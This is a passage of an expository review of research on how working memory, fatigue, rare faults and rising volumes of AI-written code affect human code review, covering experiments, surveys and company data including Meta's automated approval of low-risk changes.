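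The results leaned that way but were inconclusive. When both arrangements kept each file in one piece, the 18 participants found a median of 8.7 faults an hour with the better arrangement and 5.5 with the worse one. The gap was wider for the 11 participants with below-median working-memory spans, who found 10.1 and 5.3. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the arrangements could mix pieces from different files, the better one had a higher median but a lower mean.

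The team calculated that it needed at least 60 people but ended up with 50, spread over three comparisons. More people dropped out while looking at a poor arrangement than a good one, which made the groups harder to compare. When asked which large change was more complicated, 26 people chose the one in the worse arrangement, 13 chose the other, and 11 saw no difference. Reviewers apparently noticed the difference between the arrangements, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it changed what they found.

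### How memory fails when people trace a program

Experiments on program tracing show the errors in more detail. Tracing a program means working out by hand what it will do, step by step. Reviewers do some of this when they ask what a changed line will do to a particular value. Crichton and colleagues attributed some mistakes to confusing two variables, and these typically came at the seventh line, while ordinary arithmetic slips typically came at the third or fourth.

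A swapped-argument fault is easy to miss for much the same reason. In the small change, a reviewer who remembers that the method takes a column's old and new positions, but forgets which comes first, will see nothing wrong with the faulty call. Nobody has tested whether this is why reviewers miss such faults, but argument order is the kind of detail that people forgot while tracing.

People varied widely even on simple tasks. In the recall test by Crichton and colleagues, five of the 15 people recalled an average of nine or more of the ten values, well above the group's average. Naming the variables with ordinary nouns instead of single letters made no reliable difference, though the nouns were unrelated to the values.

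In the experiment with blurred expressions, people started tracing from the top in 45% of trials and from the final line in 55%, and most stuck to one approach. Those who started at the end had to remember what they were looking for while they found its parts, and they returned most often to the lines that combined other values. The researchers counted these returns as memory failures, but some people may have preferred to look again rather than try to remember.

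Placing each variable close to where the program used it did not reliably reduce the number of returns. This slightly weakens the case for moving related code together, although the programs were only seven lines long. When another group had to open functions one at a time, as reviewers do with files, starting from the end no longer led to more returns. Many people clicked through every function, remembered what they could and worked out the answer afterwards.

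These experiments all used artificial programs and groups of 12 to 15 people, none of whom was looking for faults. Participants were also not allowed to write anything down. Reviewers can take notes, but Crichton and colleagues point out that GitHub's pull request page has no place for throwaway ones.

### When diagrams help, and whom

A diagram can also reduce how much a reader has to remember. Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026), in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, tested this on requirements, the written statements of what a program should do. They gave 38 master's students descriptions of two simple video games and a checklist of the qualities of good requirements. Each student inspected one description as text alone and the other as text plus a diagram of the messages that pass between the parts of the system, with a week between the two inspections. The researchers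 had already measured each student's working memory and mental rotation, the ability to picture an object turned in space.

On average, the diagrams made almost no difference to detection. The researchers scored detection from 0 to 1, giving credit for problems found and penalizing false alarms. The average was 0.47 without diagrams and 0.46 with them. The effect seemed to depend on the student. With diagrams, students who scored high on both abilities were worse at detecting problems but better at explaining the ones they found.

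The detection result is weak. Its p-value was 0.077, which counts as significant only because the study used a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. More than half the students had a perfect rotation score, so any pattern involving rotation depends on the minority who did not. The result for explanations is statistically stronger, but most students got the top mark with or without diagrams.

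Broccia and colleagues suggest that students with very large working memories try to take in too much and overload themselves. But nobody measured the students' load, so the explanation is circular in the way de Jong criticized.

Sharif and colleagues had earlier asked people to find faults in diagrams of a program's structure. Broccia and colleagues report that performance on that task was only weakly and inconsistently related to working memory and mental rotation.

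### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Baum and colleagues made their software and data public, but since 2019 no one appears to have published a direct replication of their comparison between working-memory span and faults found in code. The closest studies, on requirements and diagrams, do not show that people with larger working memories generally find more faults.

Baum and colleagues nevertheless suggest that teams could send changes likely to contain delocalized faults to reviewers with high working-memory spans. The span test takes about ten minutes, but it measures something close to intelligence. The researchers made it optional for that reason, and few employees would want their manager to have the score. The test would also do little to rank a team of professionals if half of them scored near the maximum. Frequent reviewing practice, which a team can give anyone, correlated somewhat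 more strongly with finding delocalized faults (0.31) than span did.

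## What happens when one person reviews many changes in a row?

The reviewers in Baum's experiment read three changes, but a reviewer whose colleagues use coding agents may have dozens waiting. They review each one with whatever attention and patience remain after the earlier ones. No published experiment seems to follow reviewers through a queue like that. The available evidence comes from single reviews, other jobs in which people look for rare problems, and reviewers' accounts of how they feel.

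### Forty changes, then eighty

In a constructed example, a reviewer gets 40 changes a day, 5% of them contain one fault each, and the reviewer catches 60% of the faults. Two changes a day are faulty, and on average 0.8 faults get through. The team then starts using coding agents, and the queue doubles to 80 changes with the same fault rate. With half as long for each change, the reviewer catches only 40%. Four changes a day are now faulty and 2.4 faults get through, three times as many as before. The general rule is:

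faults that pass = changes × share that are faulty × (1 − share caught)

The fall from 60% to 40% is an assumption, and no study gives a real figure. The table shows how the result depends on this assumption.

| Changes a day | Faulty changes | Share of faults caught | Faults that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 80 | 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 80 | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 80 | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
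| 80 | 4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 80 | 4 | 30% | 2.8 |

A reviewer who catches the same share of faults as before will still miss twice as many, because there are twice as many to catch. Each ten-point drop in the detection rate adds another 0.4 missed faults a day. To keep missed faults at 0.8 a day, the reviewer would have to improve under the heavier load and catch 80%.

Lack of time could cause a drop even without any psychological effect. Baum's reviewers spent an average of 8.5 minutes on a change with 31 new lines. At that pace, 40 such changes take five hours and 40 minutes, and 80 take more than eleven hours. Anyone who has to review 80 in a working day will skim some of them.

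Four other mechanisms could lower detection even for a reviewer with enough time. Attention tends to fall the longer a person watches for something (the vigilance decrement). People also miss a larger share of the things they rarely see (the prevalence effect). Long stretches of demanding work cause fatigue. Task switching also makes review harder when consecutive changes are unrelated, because the reviewer has to keep a different set of facts in mind for each one.

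### Attention within a single review

The best evidence that reviewers become less likely to find faults as a review goes on comes from the five-file experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. Of the 56 developers who saw the faulty discount rule in the first file, 34 found it (61%). Of the 50 who saw it in the last file, 18 did (36%). For the other fault, a missing instruction, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, nearly three-quarters of them said that position had not affected whether they found the discount fault.

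Fregnan and colleagues suggest why the results differed for the two faults. To catch the discount fault, a reviewer has to read the comment and compare it with the code. The missing instruction is a familiar pattern, and one participant said he looked for it out of habit. If that explanation is right, reviewers will first miss the faults that need thought as their attention declines. The explanation is still a guess, because the study compared only two faults.

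The same researchers also studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects. Files that appeared later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after they accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. The correlation was modest, about −0.2. But comments only measure reviewers' activity, and a file without comments may have had nothing wrong with it.

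Rahman and colleagues used later bug fixes as a rough measure of missed faults. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to touch it included a relevant commit with a word such as "fix" or "error" in its message. This criterion is so broad that more than half of all files met it, including 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The difference is weak support for a position effect, also because a thirtieth file exists only in a large pull request and, since tools sort files alphabetically, may be a different sort of file from the first. Their figures on comments are more striking. Each additional file in a pull request cut any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut them by about 60%.

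Reviewing a series of diffs differs from the task in the classic vigilance experiments, so "vigilance decrement" is not quite the right term for its effects. Participants in those experiments watched for signals that appeared rarely and briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening, where the image stays in place until the expert chooses to move on. A diff also stays in place, so reviewers who notice that their attention lapsed can reread the line, which participants watching for a brief signal could not do. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands as they scroll past is doing a task closer to the one in the vigilance experiments.

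The vigilance decrement is well established in other fields, and code review has a similar finding. The reviewers in Fregnan's study may have lost attention, or they may just have wanted to finish. Their whole review covered about 250 lines, and nobody has shown whether the effect builds up from one change to the next or resets each time.

### Missing what is rarely there

Researchers found the prevalence effect in experiments on visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in the first experiment on the effect, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

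Experts doing their real jobs show a similar pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the women screened appeared to have cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. The comparison is imperfect because the setting changed along with the prevalence, but one would expect people to try at least as hard when they believe the patients are real.

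When targets are rare, people seem to change how much evidence they want before reporting one (their criterion) more than how well they can tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. With rare targets, people's criterion became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means that some weak results went unpublished, so the true shift may be smaller.

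People also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there when targets are rare. A code reviewer who stopped early would not search for other uses of `request_timeout`, the setting in the earlier example, and so would never open `reports.py`. A clearer diff would not fix this, because the reviewer stops early when they expect to find nothing.

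Mind wandering may link this effect to failing vigilance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time.

It is not yet known whether the prevalence effect occurs in code review. Review experiments are badly suited to testing this because researchers usually plant faults in every change. Baum's three changes all contained faults, as did Fregnan's. If the effect does occur, reviewers will catch a smaller share of faults in a queue where 95% of changes are sound than they did in these experiments.

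The effect may be weaker in review, because a reviewer has to reason about code as well as spot things in it, and usually has something to comment on. Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that 75% of the defects caught in review concern how hard the code will be to change later, rather than whether it works. But regular practice at finding common problems may do little to help reviewers find rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had people search for both common and rare targets, including the common ones did not help people find more of the rare ones.

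Laboratory studies also differ from code review in the feedback people get. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Code reviewers learn of a miss weeks later, if ever, so their criterion may shift less than laboratory figures suggest. But people can respond to rarity without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students knew how common the cancerous cells were in each block and got no feedback after the practice rounds. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51% of the cancerous ones. A reviewer who knows from experience that most changes are fine is in much the same position.

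If the effect does apply, better coding agents will help less than their lower fault rate suggests. If the agents in the example improve until only 2.5% of the 80 changes are faulty, the queue will contain two faults a day, as it did before the agents arrived. A reviewer who still catches 60% of faults will miss 0.8 a day, but one who has come to expect clean code and catches only 40% will miss 1.2, which is still half of the earlier 2.4.

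### Would planted faults keep reviewers alert?

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea with 290 users of an app where people compete to label medical images. Users got immediate feedback on images with known answers. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images. When the researchers raised the share of known images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

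A team could do the same by planting known faults in its review queue and telling reviewers immediately whether they had caught them. The tool would have to stop anyone from merging a planted fault. Reviewers would probably also query more correct code, and authors would spend time answering. Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image. The participants in these studies were sorting images, and Epping's users were producing labels to train AI, not checking its output.

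The more familiar remedy is to add a second reviewer, but Epping and colleagues found that combining judgments can fail when rarity biases everyone in the same direction. At 10% prevalence, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because the average student missed slightly more than half of them. Code review normally uses a better rule than majority vote, since one reviewer who spots a fault can stop the change. If two reviewers each miss 51% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 26% of faults will get past both. But if both expect the code to be fine, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second reviewer will help less.

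### Fatigue and the one-hour rule

Many reviewers say review tires them more than it used to. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% agreed that it now drained them more mentally, and 24% disagreed. 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. One developer said in an interview that he "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". Some of the practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) make the same complaint, and one calls reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable".

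These are the most direct recent reports of fatigue from checking AI-written code, but they do not show that tired reviewers miss more faults. Newman and colleagues did not measure fault detection. Respondents had to remember how review used to feel, and only about 9% of those invited took part.

Companies have long tried to prevent fatigue by limiting reviews. The usual advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than about 300 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Much of this advice comes from a single 2006 study, in which the software company Smart Bear followed a development group at Cisco for ten months. The group used Smart Bear's own review tool, and the blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* says the write-up reads a bit like a sales pitch.

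Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* reports that the number of defects found per thousand lines falls once a review exceeds 200 lines and is almost zero after 400, although the caption of its own chart puts the fall at 500. Jack Ganssle, an engineer who reviewed Smart Bear's book on the study, reports that engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and that their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour. He also notes that review speeds varied widely. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a short account of the same study, acknowledges that it omits the statistical methods and refers readers to the book for them.

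The main weakness is the measure. Smart Bear counted the defects reviewers found per thousand lines without knowing how many defects the code contained. Suppose a reviewer finds three of the five defects in a 100-line change, which is 30 per thousand lines. The reviewer then finds six of the ten defects in a 1,000-line change, which has fewer defects per line because most of it is code moved from one file to another. That is 6 per thousand lines, a fall of 80%, even though the reviewer caught 60% of the defects both times. The same problem affects the speed limit, because people read quickly through code that has little wrong with it.

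Baum's experiment, in which the number of faults was known, supports the direction of the advice but not a sudden collapse in detection. Reviewers found 59% of the faults in the small change and 35% in the large ones, which had 233 and 490 lines. They read the small change at about 240 lines an hour, within Smart Bear's limit, and the longest at about 1,260.

The one-hour limit has even less evidence behind it. Reviewers tend to find the easy faults early, so the number they find per hour would drop in a long session even if they never tired. Evans's radiologists read their 100 mammograms in about three hours and still missed fewer cancers than in the clinic, so an hour is not a general limit on careful looking. The figure is closer to a rule of thumb than a finding, though a break after an hour is easy to take and may well help.

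### From one change to the next

In laboratory experiments, people are slower and make more mistakes just after switching between simple tasks. Switching between code changes ought to have a larger effect, because the reviewer has more information to recall or work out again. Someone who works out which programs convert `request_timeout` from seconds, then reviews a change to a login page, may have forgotten some of those programs when a third change involves the timeout again.

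The evidence on context switching in code review consists of opinions. Some developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues said they now switch context more often, while others considered it an ordinary part of the job. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 57.6% said that listing files alphabetically makes them switch context more and adds to fatigue, but this referred to jumps between files in a single change. Baum's reviewers found fewer faults in their second large change but slightly more per hour, perhaps because both changes were to the same text editor. They would not have that familiarity in a queue of unrelated changes.

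A fairly simple experiment could measure how much switching between systems impairs review. Researchers could give all reviewers the same changes, grouped by system for half of the reviewers and shuffled for the rest, and count the faults each group found. Teams can group their queues without waiting for the result, and doing so can also help reviewers notice conflicts between changes. Developers told Newman and colleagues that rapid change makes it hard to know how pull requests depend on each other, and one team had several interdependent ones open at once. One pull request might change the timeout to milliseconds while another, written by a different agent that same morning, adds a program that still multiplies it by 1000. Each would look correct alone. A reviewer who reads them back to back has a fair chance of noticing the conflict, but one who reads thirty other changes in between has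 to remember the unit from the first.

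## What happened to review where AI raised output?

One company's records come close to the invented example of a queue that grows from 40 to 80 changes a day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and reviewers commented on a much smaller share of them. Nobody seems to have measured working memory in a company going through this. The available records of changes, comments and hours, and surveys of how review feels, can show that more work reached reviewers, but not how much a reviewer had to hold in mind.

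### A mandate to double output

The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so He and colleagues treat it as close to a best case. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

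Active developers' output rose gradually, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after their first use of an AI tool, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a control group. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026. By then the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

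Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The pull requests also got longer, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61, or about 1.7 times. Combining the two increases, the amount of code per reviewer grew about three and a half times. This is only a rough figure, because the median doesn't reflect the length of the longest changes.

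### Where the extra changes went

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

These percentages make it look as if people did less reviewing, but they are shares of a much larger total. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it later handled 310. Applying the shares to those totals gives approximate numbers:

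| What people did with the pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer stayed almost the same. In the company's records, the median reviewer likewise left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

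Reviewers completed three reviews with comments a month however long the queue was, which suggests they could do only a fixed amount of careful review. They seem to have approved the rest or left it to the AI reviewers. A shortage of time would explain this pattern as well as a shortage of attention or working memory would. Comments are also an imperfect sign of careful reading, especially when an AI reviewer has already made the obvious remarks.

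Careful review also remained slower than before the increase. Previously, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times for pull requests in general recovered only because fewer of them went through careful review.

Reviewers do not appear to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-labeled pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Review seems to have declined for all code at once, which suggests that the cause was the volume of code rather than a special trust in AI. The researchers could not see how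 the company decided which pull requests to label, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the 99 in the table had no human review because managers had decided they didn't need it. The researchers can describe how review changed, but because they studied only one company and had no comparison group, they cannot separate the effect of overloaded reviewers from the effect of that decision.

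### Why didn't reverts rise?

He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to undo more changes or repair them soon after merging, as would be expected if lighter review let more faults through. Reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. In the week after an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were busier in general, and the small difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

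Perhaps human review had never stopped many faults. Before the mandate, people were already approving half of all pull requests without comment, and so without requesting any fixes. Much of what reviewers do catch would make the code harder to change later, and missing those problems would not lead to reverts within weeks. This explanation is less convincing for reviews with comments, because people use them to ask for corrections, and their share fell by almost half.

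Automated checks may instead have replaced what people used to catch. The timing fits, since AI review spread as human review declined. But the researchers did not examine what the AI reviewers found or whether authors acted on it, so the data cannot distinguish effective automated review from a simple lack of faults to find. A company could learn more by switching off AI review for a random sample of changes and counting the faults that surfaced later. (Experiments on AI reviewers come in a later section.)

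The harm may also be slow to appear, or these measures may miss it. Nobody would revert the timeout change from the earlier example until a remote server stopped answering, which might take months. The share of AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so many of the most lightly reviewed changes had been in use for less than half a year when the data ended. He and colleagues had no records of incidents or reported bugs. Their check on later fixes covered two weeks at most, and it missed any fix by someone other than the original author.

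The check would also miss a rise in faults if thinner review let more through in both AI-authored and other pull requests. It compares the two kinds within the same month, and both were about equally likely to get a human review. It therefore tests only whether AI-written code needs more repair than other code under the same review.

At the April 2026 level of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Applied to the averages from early 2025, these increases raise the share of bug fixes from about 14% of pull requests to about 20%. The extra fixes may have dealt with old bugs that nobody had had time for. AI tools also write more consistent titles than people do, which makes fixes easier to count, but the researchers' checks suggest that this does not explain the whole increase.

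Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests overall. If a coding agent can repair a faulty change in minutes, developers may prefer repairing it to undoing it. Reverts would then make up a smaller share of pull requests even if the number of faults rose. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit the large increase in fixes and the relatively small number of reverts.

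The company evidently did not have a large number of faults so serious that developers had to undo them within weeks. Slow or unmeasured harm is the hardest possibility to dismiss. Baum's experiment suggests that larger changes make reviewers miss delocalized faults in particular, and these can easily stay hidden until a rarely used part of the system runs.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues asked developers about fatigue and also whether they could keep up with the volume of review. All four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, or did the study during an internship there. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code.

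Of the respondents who could compare review with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said that keeping up with it had become harder and 22% said easier. Overly large changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. These answers are consistent with the growth in approvals without comment, and one interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

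The survey drew 2,590 usable responses, but only a subset of respondents were asked how the size of changes and the thoroughness of review had shifted, and each of those questions got only 242 to 317 answers. Respondents also did not report a clear increase in pull requests merged before they could give a review they had wanted to give (19% said more often, 14% less often), which differs from the pattern in the telemetry. The extra volume at their company may have led mainly to less thorough reviews rather than missing ones, or people may not notice the pull requests merged without their review.

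People who had used AI for their own reviews reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who hadn't, probably because people with the longest queues are the most likely to look for help. Still, 78% of respondents said AI had made their reviews better, and 68% said it had made them faster. Reviewers can review each change faster and still fall behind if the number of changes grows more than their speed does.

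*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The study recruited some respondents from projects where coding agents were known to be active, so the 77.8% applies to people who deal with AI-authored changes, not to developers in general. That figure is also based on respondents' impressions rather than a count of pull requests.

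Their answers about how they ration reviews are more informative about load. Two-thirds of the respondents (66.5%) said they wanted an AI-authored change to pass its automated tests before they started reading. Many put off or skipped changes with vague, generic descriptions (64.9%) or very large changes that nobody had split up (51.0%). Only 13.4% said they now leave AI-authored changes until last. If these answers are accurate, the number of pull requests per reviewer overstates how much reviewers read, because it includes changes they have sent back or ignored.

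### Open-source projects and the choice of weighting

Public projects have open review histories, so researchers can compare many projects at once. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that work on AI to find out whether people still pay attention to the code. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The comparison is part of their argument that independent auditors should test developers' understanding of the code.

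People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no detected AI use, as in 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap.

Suppose one prolific developer submits 100 AI-written changes and colleagues review 60 of them. Ten other developers each submit ten and have eight reviewed. Across all changes, the review rate is 140 of 200, or 70%. Averaging the eleven developers' own rates gives about 78%, because the prolific developer now counts only once. The first figure is the better guide to how much code goes in unread, and the second to whether a typical developer's AI-written changes get less attention. The 8.1-point gap is therefore probably due more to a few people who submit many changes than to reviewers' attitude to AI.

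Data from the busiest accounts support this. The researchers set aside 42 accounts with at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter, which they took as a sign of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% later. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%.

Comments also became sparser. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written pull requests as on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on the others. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of declining attention. But the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled over the same period, and three times the code with a little over a third of the comments per line comes to about the same number of comments. Similarly, the typical reviewer's commented reviews at He's company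 stayed at three a month. The comparison is rough because the two open-source figures cover somewhat different sets of pull requests. Rates per line also have the same weakness as Smart Bear's defect counts. If AI tools write more lines to do the same job, comments per line will fall even when reviewers are just as careful.

Human review recovered in another set of public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the figure had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. At He's company, the share that nobody reviewed rose to 32%. The policies may explain the difference, since that company had deliberately moved review to AI, whereas a volunteer maintainer is responsible for whatever gets merged.

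The open-source result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the change. Agent-written code gets independent review about as often as other code, or more often, if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. The distinction matters a lot for the timeout change because the developer who asked for the new unit is likely to share the agent's assumption about which programs use it.

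### Figures from many companies

Companies that sell development tools publish the largest data sets. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear it just changed its address* reports figures from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Among 22,000 developers on Faros's system, high AI adoption was associated with a 441% rise in median review time and 31% more pull requests merged without human review. The 31% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it refers to a count and the total number of pull requests grew by more than 31%, the share merged without review fell. Median review time may include days when a change sat unread, so it isn't a measure of effort.

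NetForemost also cites CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing. CircleCI reports that average throughput rose 59% in a year, while the median team's throughput on the main branch, from which finished code goes to users, fell 7%. A few very active teams can raise an average even when the median falls. In a talk on AI Engineer's site, Jellyfish's then head of research drew on about 20 million pull requests from roughly 1,000 companies. These companies are customers of Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, so they may not represent companies that don't buy such tools.

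Independent economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a similar gap between writing and finishing code in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. According to MIT Sloan, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Review comes between the two, so the result is consistent with a shortage of reviewers, but it does not measure one. Testing could also account for part of the gap, as could code that people wrote and then decided not to use.

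### Taking the easy changes out of the queue

Meta has responded to the extra volume by letting software approve some changes with no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, all Meta-affiliated) reports that significant lines per human-submitted change rose 105.9% in a year. Developers also submitted 51% more changes a month, and coding agents were responsible for more than 80% of that increase. Together, these figures suggest about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same year.

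Meta's RADAR system first checks where a change came from and rules out certain kinds of code. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble once deployed, and only changes below a set risk level continue. Next, a language model reviews the change and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or correcting a comment. If the change passes the remaining automated checks, RADAR merges it. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

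Changes that went through RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Because Meta had already picked out these changes as low-risk, the comparison mainly shows that Meta can recognize safe changes. It provides little evidence about whether software reviews as well as people do. To find out what a human reviewer would have added, Meta could send a random sample of the eligible changes to people and compare the results.

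A system like this affects which changes reviewers see as well as how many. In the earlier example, a reviewer has 80 changes a day, four of them faulty. If software correctly removes 40 sound ones, the reviewer has twice as long for each of the rest, and one in ten is faulty instead of one in twenty. The extra time should help, and so might the higher share of faults, if reviewers do miss more when faults are rare. But the remaining 40 are the ones the software classified as too risky or too complicated to approve. They probably already took up most of the reviewer's effort, so halving the queue would reduce the work by much less than half.

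## Do people read AI-generated code differently?

People might read an agent's pull request differently because they know AI wrote it, or because the code differs from what a colleague would have written. Records of ordinary work can't separate the two causes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labeled pull requests received slightly more human comments than others, perhaps because reviewers distrusted the label or because the code gave them more to comment on. Experimenters can isolate the label's effect by attaching it to code that a person wrote. Isolating the code's effect is harder. Most of the evidence on it comes from surveys and from studies that compare programs without asking anyone to review them.

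### The same code with an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review four Python files, each about 77 lines long and presented as a pull request. The code came from open-source projects as they stood before October 2021, so people had written all of it. The researchers labeled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool and varied which reviewers saw the label on each passage.

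An eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, and the jumps between them. Reviewers fixated on labeled passages for an estimated 39% longer, with a plausible range of 9% to 75%, before adjusting for the particular passage. The label added 5 seconds on a six-line passage that otherwise took about 15 seconds, 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line passage, and almost no time on very short passages. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, but the label did not change their length.

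Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time but were no more thorough. That conclusion may be too strong, because jump length measures only how far the eye moves at a time. Someone who read a passage twice would make jumps of the same length and might understand it better.

The longer viewing times don't show that people reviewed the files better, either. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score how many the participants found, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. They cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which longer fixation on faulty code was associated with finding more faults, but people can also look longer because they are confused. Participants wrote comments and gave a verdict on each file, so scoring those might show whether the extra seconds helped.

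The label also displayed the prompt supposedly given to the AI tool. Fourteen participants said they used it, and some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore come from having more information to compare rather than from knowing that AI was involved.

Twenty participants said the label did not change how they reviewed. The other twelve changed what they looked for. Those with more trust in AI focused on style and consistency, while those with less trust checked the logic. A reviewer focused on style and consistency could spend an extra minute on the timeout change from the earlier example and still not ask which other programs read the setting.

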